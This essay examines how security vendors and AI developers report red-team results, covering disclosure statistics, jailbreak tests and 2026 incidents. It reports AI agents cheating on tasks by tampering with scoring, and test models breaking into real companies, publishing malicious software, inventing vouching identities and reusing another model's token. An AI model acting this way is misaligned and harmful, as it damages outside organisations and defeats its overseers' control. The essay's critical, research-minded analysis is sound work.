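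Readers must also know that the company has a result to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change their firm's share price but not otherwise harm the business. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no information, so they don't assume the worst.

A simple case shows how much a company could hide. Suppose security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers think there is a probability q that a company has tested its product. The company will publish its score if it is higher than readers would guess from silence. That guess depends in turn on which scores companies withhold, and the two are consistent only if companies withhold every score below

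100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If readers think there is a 50% chance that the company has tested, it can withhold any score below 41. The threshold falls to 24 if they are 90% sure and to 9 if they are 99% sure. The company discloses every score only when readers are certain that it has tested.

In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that the disclosure threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. This suggests that even a public list of engagements without their results could push companies to publish more, because customers would know which results were missing.

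The list would work only if customers drew the sceptical conclusion, and many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. Receivers knew that the sender had seen a number, so Dye's explanation for silence did not apply. In theory, senders should have revealed every number except the lowest, and receivers should have taken silence to mean the lowest.

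Instead, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender revealed nothing. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess. Those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were taking advantage of a real mistake.

Receivers improved when the experimenters told them the true number after every round. Customers of AI products can seldom get such feedback, since they may never learn how secure a product was. The VoxEU article reports a more practical remedy, telling receivers how often senders had revealed each number. Receivers then guessed better and senders disclosed more, though still not everything. An industry body could similarly publish how often security firms write up clean engagements and how often they write up failures.

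Partial disclosure can also make a gap harder to notice. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, senders who could reveal one or both of two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than senders with a single attribute, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they revealed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious. A developer that publishes detailed results about data leaks may therefore face few questions about its fraud tests.

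Professional buyers may be more sceptical than the participants in these games. But a buyer who always assumed the worst would also make mistakes, because some companies have good reasons to stay silent. How much a buyer can infer from silence depends on whether the reason for it applies to clean results as well as to failures. Silence is nearly uninformative when a contract forbids the firm to publish anything, but it is a sign that testers found something when the policy is to withhold only dangerous findings.

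### Reasons for withholding results

The reasons security firms and developers give for withholding details seldom justify withholding the counts of engagements and outcomes. In the 12-site example, a count such as "12 engagements, nine clean, three failures" would be much more useful to a customer than three clean write-ups. The customer could estimate a failure rate of 25%, although the estimate would be imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from 5% to 57%.

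A client may want an engagement kept confidential to avoid revealing its name, its systems or its weaknesses. In principle this applies equally to clean results, but clients with clean results are probably quicker to give permission to publish. Even if a firm publishes everything its clients allow, its published engagements will therefore overrepresent clean results.

Even a total that leaves out clients' names can reveal a client's result when there are few clients. If a firm has tested two banks and reports one failure, the bank that passed knows that the other one failed. The firm can avoid this by combining sectors or reporting once a year. Some contracts forbid the firm even to acknowledge an engagement, so the firm needs the client's consent to include that engagement in a total. It could ask for consent when the parties sign the contract, before anyone knows whether the result will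 be embarrassing.

Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw puts every customer at risk. This is a strong reason to delay the details, but it applies only to failures. If a firm immediately publishes engagements that found no flaws and holds back failures until the developer has fixed them, its public record will always look better than its full record.

Publishing a count can also be risky, because an announcement that testers broke a named product at nine of 12 sites might encourage attackers to try it, even if it gives no hint of how. The firm could avoid this by immediately publishing the number of engagements whose results it is withholding, then releasing the outcomes by a fixed date. Until then, readers could at least calculate worst-case bounds. Without a deadline, a developer that never fixed the flaw could keep the failure out of the record indefinitely.

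Publishing red-team results can enable misuse. A test of whether a model will help build a weapon may produce dangerous answers, and a test of its safeguards may produce instructions for getting past them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that work on testing AI, advises evaluators to withhold from the public anything that could help an attacker. They can share more with the developer, and with governments or other trusted bodies. The public should still get a general description of the data and set-up, with enough information to assess the results.

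An overall success rate will rarely help an attacker, but a breakdown by category of request might. An attacker who sees that one category succeeds ten times as often as the others knows where to start. A firm can publish the overall rate and give the breakdown only to the developer and a regulator.

If a company publishes its test questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the test will no longer measure anything useful. The AAIMES Network therefore recommends keeping much of a test set private. This is a reason to withhold the questions, but not the number of questions or how many a model failed, because those counts would not help anyone train on the questions.

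The network asks evaluators to be as open as is safe, and to publish at least the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest of an evaluation. These requirements would improve every published write-up in the 12-site example. But evaluators do not have to report how many evaluations they ran and left unpublished, so the firm could meet every requirement without mentioning the other nine sites.

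Firms may object that raw failure counts are unfair, because thorough testers record more failures than hurried ones and customers may conclude that the product they tested is worse. This is a good reason to publish the testers' time and experience next to the count, but a weak reason to publish only clean results, which give customers even less information about how hard the testers tried.

Requiring companies to publish how many engagements they run might also discourage them from testing at all, as in the example from *Strategic Sample Selection*. A company that commissions a red team to find its own weaknesses needs to be able to learn about them privately. A narrower rule would preserve that privacy by requiring a company to publish the number of engagements for a product only if it used any of them to support a public claim about that product.

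The rule would need a definition of an engagement that nobody could change afterwards. Otherwise the firm could reclassify a failed visit as a pilot, or an abandoned one as a scoping exercise, and remove both from the denominator. Counting every engagement from the day the parties sign the contract would prevent this, if someone outside the firm could see the contracts.

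## How security vendors report their tests

A rule that counted every engagement from the signing of its contract would be a large change for the security industry. After a penetration test or red-team engagement, a firm normally gives the client a confidential report on the weaknesses it found and how to fix them. The client, who paid for the report, decides who else may read it, so the public learns about such tests mostly from material the firm reworks as marketing.

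### Case studies and annual figures

In an anonymised case study, a firm describes how it broke into an unnamed bank or hospital. If true, the account shows that the attack worked at least once, but outsiders cannot retry the attack or ask the client about it. They also cannot tell whether two anonymous accounts describe the same client, so if a firm uses one bank in a case study, a conference talk and a sales presentation, a reader may count three banks.

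Many vendors also publish annual statistics about the tests they ran or the attacks they saw. These cover only the vendor's own customers, who had particular reasons to buy. Customers who came because of a recent breach make the average look worse, and customers with large security budgets make it look better, so a reader can't tell which way the statistics are biased.

A pooled figure may also reflect one or two clients more than the rest. Suppose the firm in the 12-site example reports that 30% of its 10,000 attack attempts on AI agents succeeded last year, across 50 clients. If one client ordered half of the attempts and 2,700 of those succeeded, the other 49 clients had 300 successes in 5,000 attempts, or 6%.

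Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research found an extreme form of this problem in surveys of cybercrime losses. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), they consider a survey of 1,000 people used to estimate losses across a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person claiming to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, and the organisers generally did not verify the answers. Exaggerated answers do not cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that in most such surveys, most of the estimated total came from a small minority of answers, sometimes only one or two.

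A security vendor can guard against this by publishing the result for its median client next to the average, along with the share of the total that came from its largest client. Neither figure would identify a client in a group of 50.

### What 26 testing firms told CREST

CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing firms, published a study of threat-led penetration testing in November 2026. In this kind of test, the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular organisation, often a bank. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that the study drew on answers from 26 providers and on two industry roundtables.

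Its main finding is that 21 of the 26 providers (81%) use AI beyond the experimental stage. If they were a random sample of all such providers, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 61% to 93%. But these firms chose to answer a survey about AI, so the true share could lie outside that range.

Some of the percentages are based on fewer than 26 firms. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allows AI to carry out testing on its own. Zero out of 11 has an upper bound of 24%, so up to about a quarter of regulated providers might allow it. The 68% who ranked control of the test among their top three risks could be 17 of 25 firms. It cannot be a share of 26, because 17 firms would be 65% and 18 would be 69%.

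Among providers that use AI to imitate attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic. That could be anywhere from 6 firms out of 7 to 19 out of 22. If it was 6 out of 7, the 95% confidence interval starts at 42%. More importantly, these firms were rating a service they sell. A client would learn more by having its own staff compare attacks prepared with and without AI.

Providers usually require a person to approve the AI's actions, and Pogorelec notes that the delays can affect the assessment of how well a client detects and responds to an attack. A real attacker would not wait for approval, so defenders may seem quicker in the test than they would be in a real attack. CREST recommends that providers document any change to the test conditions and consider how it affects their conclusions. It also warns that AI models may produce generic threat assessments that make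 attackers hard to tell apart. A client that pays for an imitation of a specific criminal group could then get a generic attack instead.

### Antivirus tests and product evaluations

Buyers of antivirus software have long faced competing claims about which product catches the most malware. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members are mostly antivirus vendors and testing laboratories, responded with a testing protocol. A laboratory that follows it notifies the vendors and submits a test plan before testing begins. The vendors can comment on the plan, and AMTSO later checks whether the laboratory followed the protocol.

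Advance notice makes it much harder to drop an unwelcome test quietly, because readers can look for the results of every announced test. It also prevents a laboratory from changing the scoring rule once it knows who would win. But AMTSO's members include the companies whose products the laboratories test. In 2018 the laboratory NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several vendors, alleging that they had conspired against testers who did not follow the protocol. It later withdrew the suit.

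MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, evaluates security products by imitating the behaviour of known attackers. It tests the products of vendors that have agreed to take part and publishes detailed results for each, but does not rank them. Vendors quote whichever measure favours them, so several can truthfully announce a perfect score or first place after the same round.

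This selection does less harm than the selection in the 12-site example because the full results are public. A buyer who doubts a vendor's "100%" can look up what the figure measures and the product's other results.

### Thirty-seven prompts and fifty

AI security vendors often publish results from a few dozen prompts. In early 2025, Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, put 37 adversarial prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported that the model resisted all of them. With no failures in 37 trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 7.8%, or about one prompt in 13. If an unsafe model fails on 1 such prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only about a sixth.

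Cisco reported the opposite result for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and all 50 attacks succeeded. The lower 95% confidence bound on the attack success rate is 94%.

Both samples are small, but Cisco's supports its claim much better. In each case the true rate could differ from the reported one by six to eight percentage points. That hardly matters for judging whether R1 is easy to attack, since 94% and 100% lead to the same decision. It matters a great deal for Claude, because a model that fails on 7% of such prompts is very different from one that never fails. Cisco also drew its prompts at random, so its bound applies to all of HarmBench under the same attack method.

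Cisco's headline result was that its attacks succeeded on all 50 prompts against R1. They succeeded on 48 (96%) against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 13 (26%) against OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance, but the data do not show that R1 was easier to attack than Llama. Those two models differed by two prompts, and if they were equally vulnerable and refused two prompts between them, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time.

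Both companies had something to sell. Cisco had launched a product for protecting AI applications earlier the same month, so a model that failed every test was good publicity for the product. Anyone could rerun Cisco's test with the public prompts, which makes the company's commercial interest less of a worry.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a larger project, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 AI models. The set that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

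Each score is the average of 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some scenarios must have had several variants, or some models must have had missing runs, because the scores of 4.1% and 62.8% are not multiples of 0.8%. With one variant per scenario and no missing runs, each model would have had 125 runs, and each instance of cheating would have added 0.8 points to its score. Astra's score would then reflect a single instance.

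The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Each of the 25 scenarios makes up 4 points of the average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, which could mean that they cheated nearly every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere, or that they cheated in about one in 25 runs in every scenario. Companies deploying them would want to know which. The 3.3-point gap between Astra and the two Claude models is also smaller than the 4 points that one scenario can add. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more reliable, since a model can average 62.8% only if it cheats in at least 16 scenarios.

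Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. An interval calculated from the 25 scenarios can't account for how Gray Swan's researchers chose them. A reader needs to know whether the researchers wrote 25 and used them all, or wrote more and kept the ones that separated the models best. Either approach can be reasonable, but the second makes the differences between models larger than they would be on typical tasks.

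Small changes to a scenario can reverse its result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which an Astra model had to show its own ability at chess and could secretly use a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 runs, but in none of five after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability". These samples are small, but the lower bound for the first rate is 86% and the upper bound for the second is 45%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Hoang argues that the original instructions were ambiguous and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have interpreted them as permission to use the program. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, the model's average would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%.

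Cheating rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. Dreadnode, another AI security company, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of successful runs in the baseline condition involved cheating, and compares this with 0.3% in an earlier audit by NIST. But NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not just successful ones. Dreadnode's percentages imply about 210 successes in 506 baseline runs, 78 of them by cheating, so about 15% of all runs succeeded by cheating. That is about 50 times NIST's figure, but less than half of the reported 37.1%.

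The 1,518 runs in the Dreadnode study work out to one per combination of model, task and prompt. Kouremetis found that four models cheated more under a prompt that forbade cheating. Each model ran each of the 23 tasks only once per prompt, so a change of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

Gray Swan has a stronger publication policy than the firm in the 12-site example. The company says its researchers test each new release and publish every result. But coverage is uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight, and only 20 of the 78 models have a cheating score. Readers can at least see which tests are missing.

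Readers still have to check what each percentage measures. Gray Swan reports the chance of success within one attempt for its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Faisal reports a rate of 94.3% in "15 attempts" for an Nvidia model, in a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent through the material it reads. This is presumably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It cannot be the share of 15 attempts that succeeded, because 14 successes would be 93.3%. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce 94.3%.

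Gray Swan also runs public competitions, where success can be spread unevenly. In the November 2026 competition, participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's defences 157,308 times, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate is therefore a poor guide to what either a typical or a skilled participant could do.

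Gray Swan has commercial ties to the developers it ranks. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company's *Latest News* announces a $40 million funding round and names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions that Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top seven places for cheating.

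None of this shows that the ranking is wrong. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hijacking, so the tracker does not favour the same developers throughout. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests as they could repeat Cisco's. Readers can download the results for each model and environment and check the averages, but they have to trust Gray Swan's choice of scenarios and its scoring.

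### The Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026, Irregular, a testing company based in Tel Aviv, had to report on failures in its own tests. It builds simulated networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack before release. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that the company raised $80 million in 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All three disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests in Irregular's environments.

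Anthropic was first. On 21 July, OpenAI had announced that some of its models had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Irregular was not involved in that environment. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that six of those runs had gone wrong, in three incidents. In each incident, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

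In the first incident, the name Irregular invented for a target company matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to get into a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, identified it as real and stopped. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

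OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August, saying that Irregular had notified it on 29 July. It described one test in which a model attacked a real website whose name matched that of an invented target, but did not name the model or give the number of runs. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access through its evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at another company. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta had neither confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's systems nor released a full incident report.

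Irregular published its own postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August, after waiting for its customers to comment. It explained that a model's instructions had included both the invented company name and the internal addresses where the target was supposed to be. In "a handful of cases", models had targeted the real domain instead. Irregular put the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It did not give the number of incidents or simulations, though it would almost certainly have needed both to calculate the rate.

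Irregular argued that the cases its customers had disclosed were "not materially separate incidents", because they came from the same issue in a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared cause does not make several events one incident, and that Irregular had linked internet access to many incidents at several organisations elsewhere in its post.

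The events can support several counts, depending on what one wants to know. Anthropic's July disclosure alone provides these:

| What a reader might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Underlying causes (internet access left open) | 1 |
| Test scenarios | 3 |
| Models | 3 |
| Organisations broken into | 3 |
| Runs | 6 |
| Real systems that installed the malicious software | 15 |

An engineer fixing the test environment has good reason to count causes, but assessing harm requires the number of organisations, and estimating a rate requires the number of runs. Irregular's argument justifies publishing the smallest count, but not withholding the others.

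Irregular's argument also conflicts with the account of its customer, Anthropic. Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic reported a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The two accounts are consistent only if Irregular meant that OpenAI's and Meta's cases matched Anthropic's first incident, in which case its argument leaves out Anthropic's other two.

Woodward also objected that Irregular gave three different explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and the fact that new domains can appear after engineers have designed a test. Checking names continuously, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only the last. He thought Irregular's statement that it had found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems could mislead, because its customers are the AI developers and the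 models attacked outside organisations.

Woodward added that an outside reader could not test anything in the post. This is slightly overstated, since readers could compare the claim about a single scenario with Anthropic's account. The Record also mistakenly reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the affected outsiders, when Irregular had written twice that it had.

### How the UK institute reported its own incident

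On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

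Like Irregular, AISI maintained that its 19 cases were not separate incidents, because most of them came from one sustained effort by one model. But it published the counts as well, so readers don't have to accept its grouping. The accounts differ mainly in their numbers:

| Published account | Total runs | Runs that went wrong | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | 6 | Two of the three involved |
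| OpenAI, on Irregular's tests | Not given | Not given | None |
| Irregular | Not given | "A handful" | None |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | Both of those involved |

AISI also gave the dates and explained how it had detected the activity, and it planned an outside review by METR, an independent testing organisation. Its 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. AISI had an easier task than Irregular in one respect, because it had no duty of confidence to commercial clients. But Irregular's three customers had already made their cases public, so a total would have revealed little about them.

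### What readers could calculate

A reader can calculate from AISI's figures that the models took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, with an exact 95% interval from 4% to 15%. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs combined, which gives an upper bound of 6.6% on their combined rate.

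These intervals are valid only if the runs were independent, and AISI's disclosures show that they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a login token left by another developer's model. Some later failures might therefore not have happened without the earlier ones, and the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals indicate.

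Readers can conclude much less from Irregular's postmortem. By 14 August, Anthropic had reported six runs, and OpenAI and Meta must have had at least one each. If Irregular's count includes all eight, a rate below 1 in 10,000 means that Irregular ran more than 80,000 advanced simulations. Readers can't work out the actual number of simulations, the number of incidents or the rate for any one model.

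The rate also has the wrong denominator for judging how readily models attack a real target they come across. Most of the simulations presumably did not involve a company name that matched a real domain. Suppose the faulty scenario accounted for 300 of 80,000 simulations and six of the attacks. Those attacks would have occurred in about 1 in 13,000 of all simulations, but in 1 in 50 of those where a model could make that mistake. Irregular argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any specific model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That may be true of the models' ability, but readers would need the number of runs for each model to judge whether some were more willing to attack than others.

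Anthropic's figures are more useful, but they raise the same question. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The denominator includes all runs in which Anthropic thought its models could have reached the internet, many of them from tests unlike the three that went wrong. Four of the six runs came from one test, so there were fewer than six independent events.

### Later statements

After the postmortem, Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Calcalist in *We still have a lot to improve* that the models had behaved properly in the "vast majority" of cases. He said the company was shifting its focus from what had happened to helping the industry prepare. Irregular repeated the rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 and its plan to publish a white paper on safe testing, but still gave no total.

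In September, Anthropic corrected its count because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. This brought the total to seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is 1 in 69 million, which sounds far more reassuring than 1 in 23,500, but searching more transcripts didn't make any of the incidents less serious.

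Anthropic also revised its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it had stressed that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it considered their reasoning biased towards that conclusion and regretted basing such strong claims on what they had written. In the July disclosure, Anthropic had also noted that the most recent model was the one that stopped when it realised its target was real, but cautioned about drawing conclusions from three incidents. To test how far that run could be trusted, Anthropic restarted the model from different points in it, and the model carried on with the attack most of the time.

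## How AI developers report red-team results

Anthropic could correct its incident count because it still had the transcripts. People outside the company have only what it publishes. For most tests, that is the system card, in which a developer reports the tests done on a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long, and about four of those pages cover attempts to get past Fable's hacking safeguards.

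### Four tests of one set of safeguards

Three outside firms and Anthropic itself attacked those safeguards. The section on their work gives these details:

| Test | Attempts | Reported result | Testers | Hours | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks | Not given | About 74 | Not given |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon | Not given | Not given | Not given |
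| Gray Swan, requests for information | 200 queries | 2 successes | Automated | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's internal attacker | 8 runs per model | Shown only in a chart | Automated | Not given | 400 calls to the model |

All four tests presumably used the final version of Fable 5.1, since Anthropic says its evaluations did unless it specifies otherwise. Readers can't be certain, though, because Anthropic also says outside evaluators test different iterations of a model. Anthropic thanks its outside testers and says the relevant sections describe their contributions, which suggests that no firm is missing. Individual tests could still be missing, because a firm that ran three tests and reported one would appear the same way.

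The 6,700-prompt campaign may not be the strongest evidence in the table, because its prompts may not be independent. 10a Labs mixed automated and manual prompts, and thousands of the automated ones may be variants of a few ideas. If the prompts were independent and none succeeded, the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate would be about 1 in 2,200. If the firm adapted its prompts as it went, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, and the bound after one unsuccessful trial would be 95%. The firm also described refusals as "consistently restrictive", which can't be converted into a rate.

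Gray Swan's result is easier to use. Its automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for two of 100 dual-use queries, whose answers have both harmful and legitimate uses. The upper bound for the harmful queries is 3%, and the exact 95% interval for the dual-use queries runs from 0.2% to 7%. The result doesn't include the number of tries at each query. Two successes in 100 would be much stronger evidence that the model resists attack if the attacker had 50 tries at each query than if it had one.

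Anthropic's internal test has the clearest stopping rule. An automated attacker gets at most 400 calls to the model, and a program checks whether the attacker reached a specified goal. Anthropic also lists its changes since its previous report. It removed two tasks that had stopped working, added seven, replaced one of its graders and reran the test on three older models, which keeps the comparison fair. It concludes that Fable 5.1 is "comparably robust" to its predecessor, Fable 5, but eight runs per task against each model are few for a claim of equality. If the attacker completed a task in one of eight runs against one model and four of eight against the other, chance could easily explain the difference.

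### Eleven breaks, or none

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and discounted one because its policy permits what the model did. Six of the remaining ten sessions produced no working exploit (a program or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw). The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The card is therefore correct that Trajectory Labs never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

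The same 74 hours of work produced 11, 10, 4 or 0 failures, depending on the scoring rule. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail to show this. A company that published only the last figure would have reported no failures. But a real attacker can use as many models as they like, so the count of 4 is at least as relevant to a safety claim as the count of 0.

Anthropic adds that it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided. A control that gives the second model the same four tasks without any output from Fable would test this prediction. If the second model still succeeds, those sessions are weak evidence against the safeguards, but if it fails, Fable contributed something the attackers needed.

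The section doesn't give the number of tasks, which is the natural denominator, although it notes that Trajectory Labs used the same tasks for two earlier cards. Candidate breaks on four tasks would be alarming if there were only five tasks, but much less so if there were 50. The number of requests is a poor substitute, because 6,500 in 74 hours is one every 41 seconds, so software probably sent many of them as part of longer attempts.

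Anthropic sums up all this work by saying it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, makes the same claim about that model. The company rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Its example of a critical jailbreak scores high on all four. The claim can therefore be true even if there is a jailbreak that works on a single task or takes days of skilled effort. The ratings are a sensible way to decide which problems to fix first, but a reader would be wrong to take "no critical jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak".

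### Rates that a reader can check

Older documents gave less detail. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated between 2023 and May 2025. Only one measured outcome had exact counts of both failures and trials. It must be Claude 2's four flagged prompts out of 328, since that model card was among the nine. None of the nine reported how similar the results from related prompts were.

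The Fable 5.1 card is better than the documents Kaur reviewed at giving exact counts, such as Gray Swan's two successes in 200 queries. Its external results are no more informative about correlation than those documents. One company's recent card isn't enough evidence that the whole industry has improved.

Other figures in the same card have no counts. In a test of single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time when developers accessed it directly, and 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions. The failure rate is 11 times higher with direct access, so it matters that Anthropic printed both. Anthropic also says its grading was deliberately strict and flagged many responses that discouraged the harmful activity. But the table gives margins of error without the number of prompts. If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals,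 Fable 5.1's margin with direct access (0.73 points) implies about 3,600 independent responses, while Claude Opus 5's (0.16 points) implies about 53,000. Anthropic doesn't explain this large difference in the table or the text beside it.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises the company's system cards, gives more usable figures for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October (Anthropic, 2026). Testers gave the model 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, and it refused 84.3% of the time. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. If the ten runs of each request always had the same result, it would be about 9 points. The improvement from the previous Haiku model, which refused 66.6% of the time, exceeds the margin of error under either assumption. The gaps between Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%) and Opus 5.5 (81.0%) may be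 due to chance, unless a request-by-request comparison shows a consistent pattern.

Haiku 5.5 also refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks in which it controlled a computer. No whole number of tasks out of 112 gives 82.6%, but 185 out of 224 does, so Anthropic probably ran each task twice. In another test, an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material that the model would read. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded, so up to ten of the 10,800 attempts could have worked. If all ten were in one scenario, the success rate there would be 5%, which would matter to a customer with a similar product.

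### Safer than the last model

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor instead of giving a rate. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" in the model's system card, citing internal and external testing. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers.

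The results of such comparisons depend on where the attacks came from. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but on unrelated ones. If testers collect the requests that defeated the older model and give them to both, the older model will fail every time and the newer one about 5% of the time. The newer model will look 20 times safer, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI retests jailbreaks from earlier periods, which is a good way to check that repairs have lasted. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers, which are better evidence of a general improvement if the attackers had as much time and freedom against Sol as against Astra.

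Developers also train on what red-teamers find. OpenAI says that, for GPT-5.6, it used automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks that worked across many requests, then improved its safeguards against them. This makes the product safer, but those jailbreaks can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Google's model card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates. A reader who learns that attacks succeed half as often can't tell whether the rate fell from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. According to the article, OpenAI's original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. That is about 12 hours each, which helps a reader judge the testers' effort but not what they found. These companies have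 since released newer models, so the article is evidence only of how they reported results at the time.

### A claim of danger: Claude Mythos Preview

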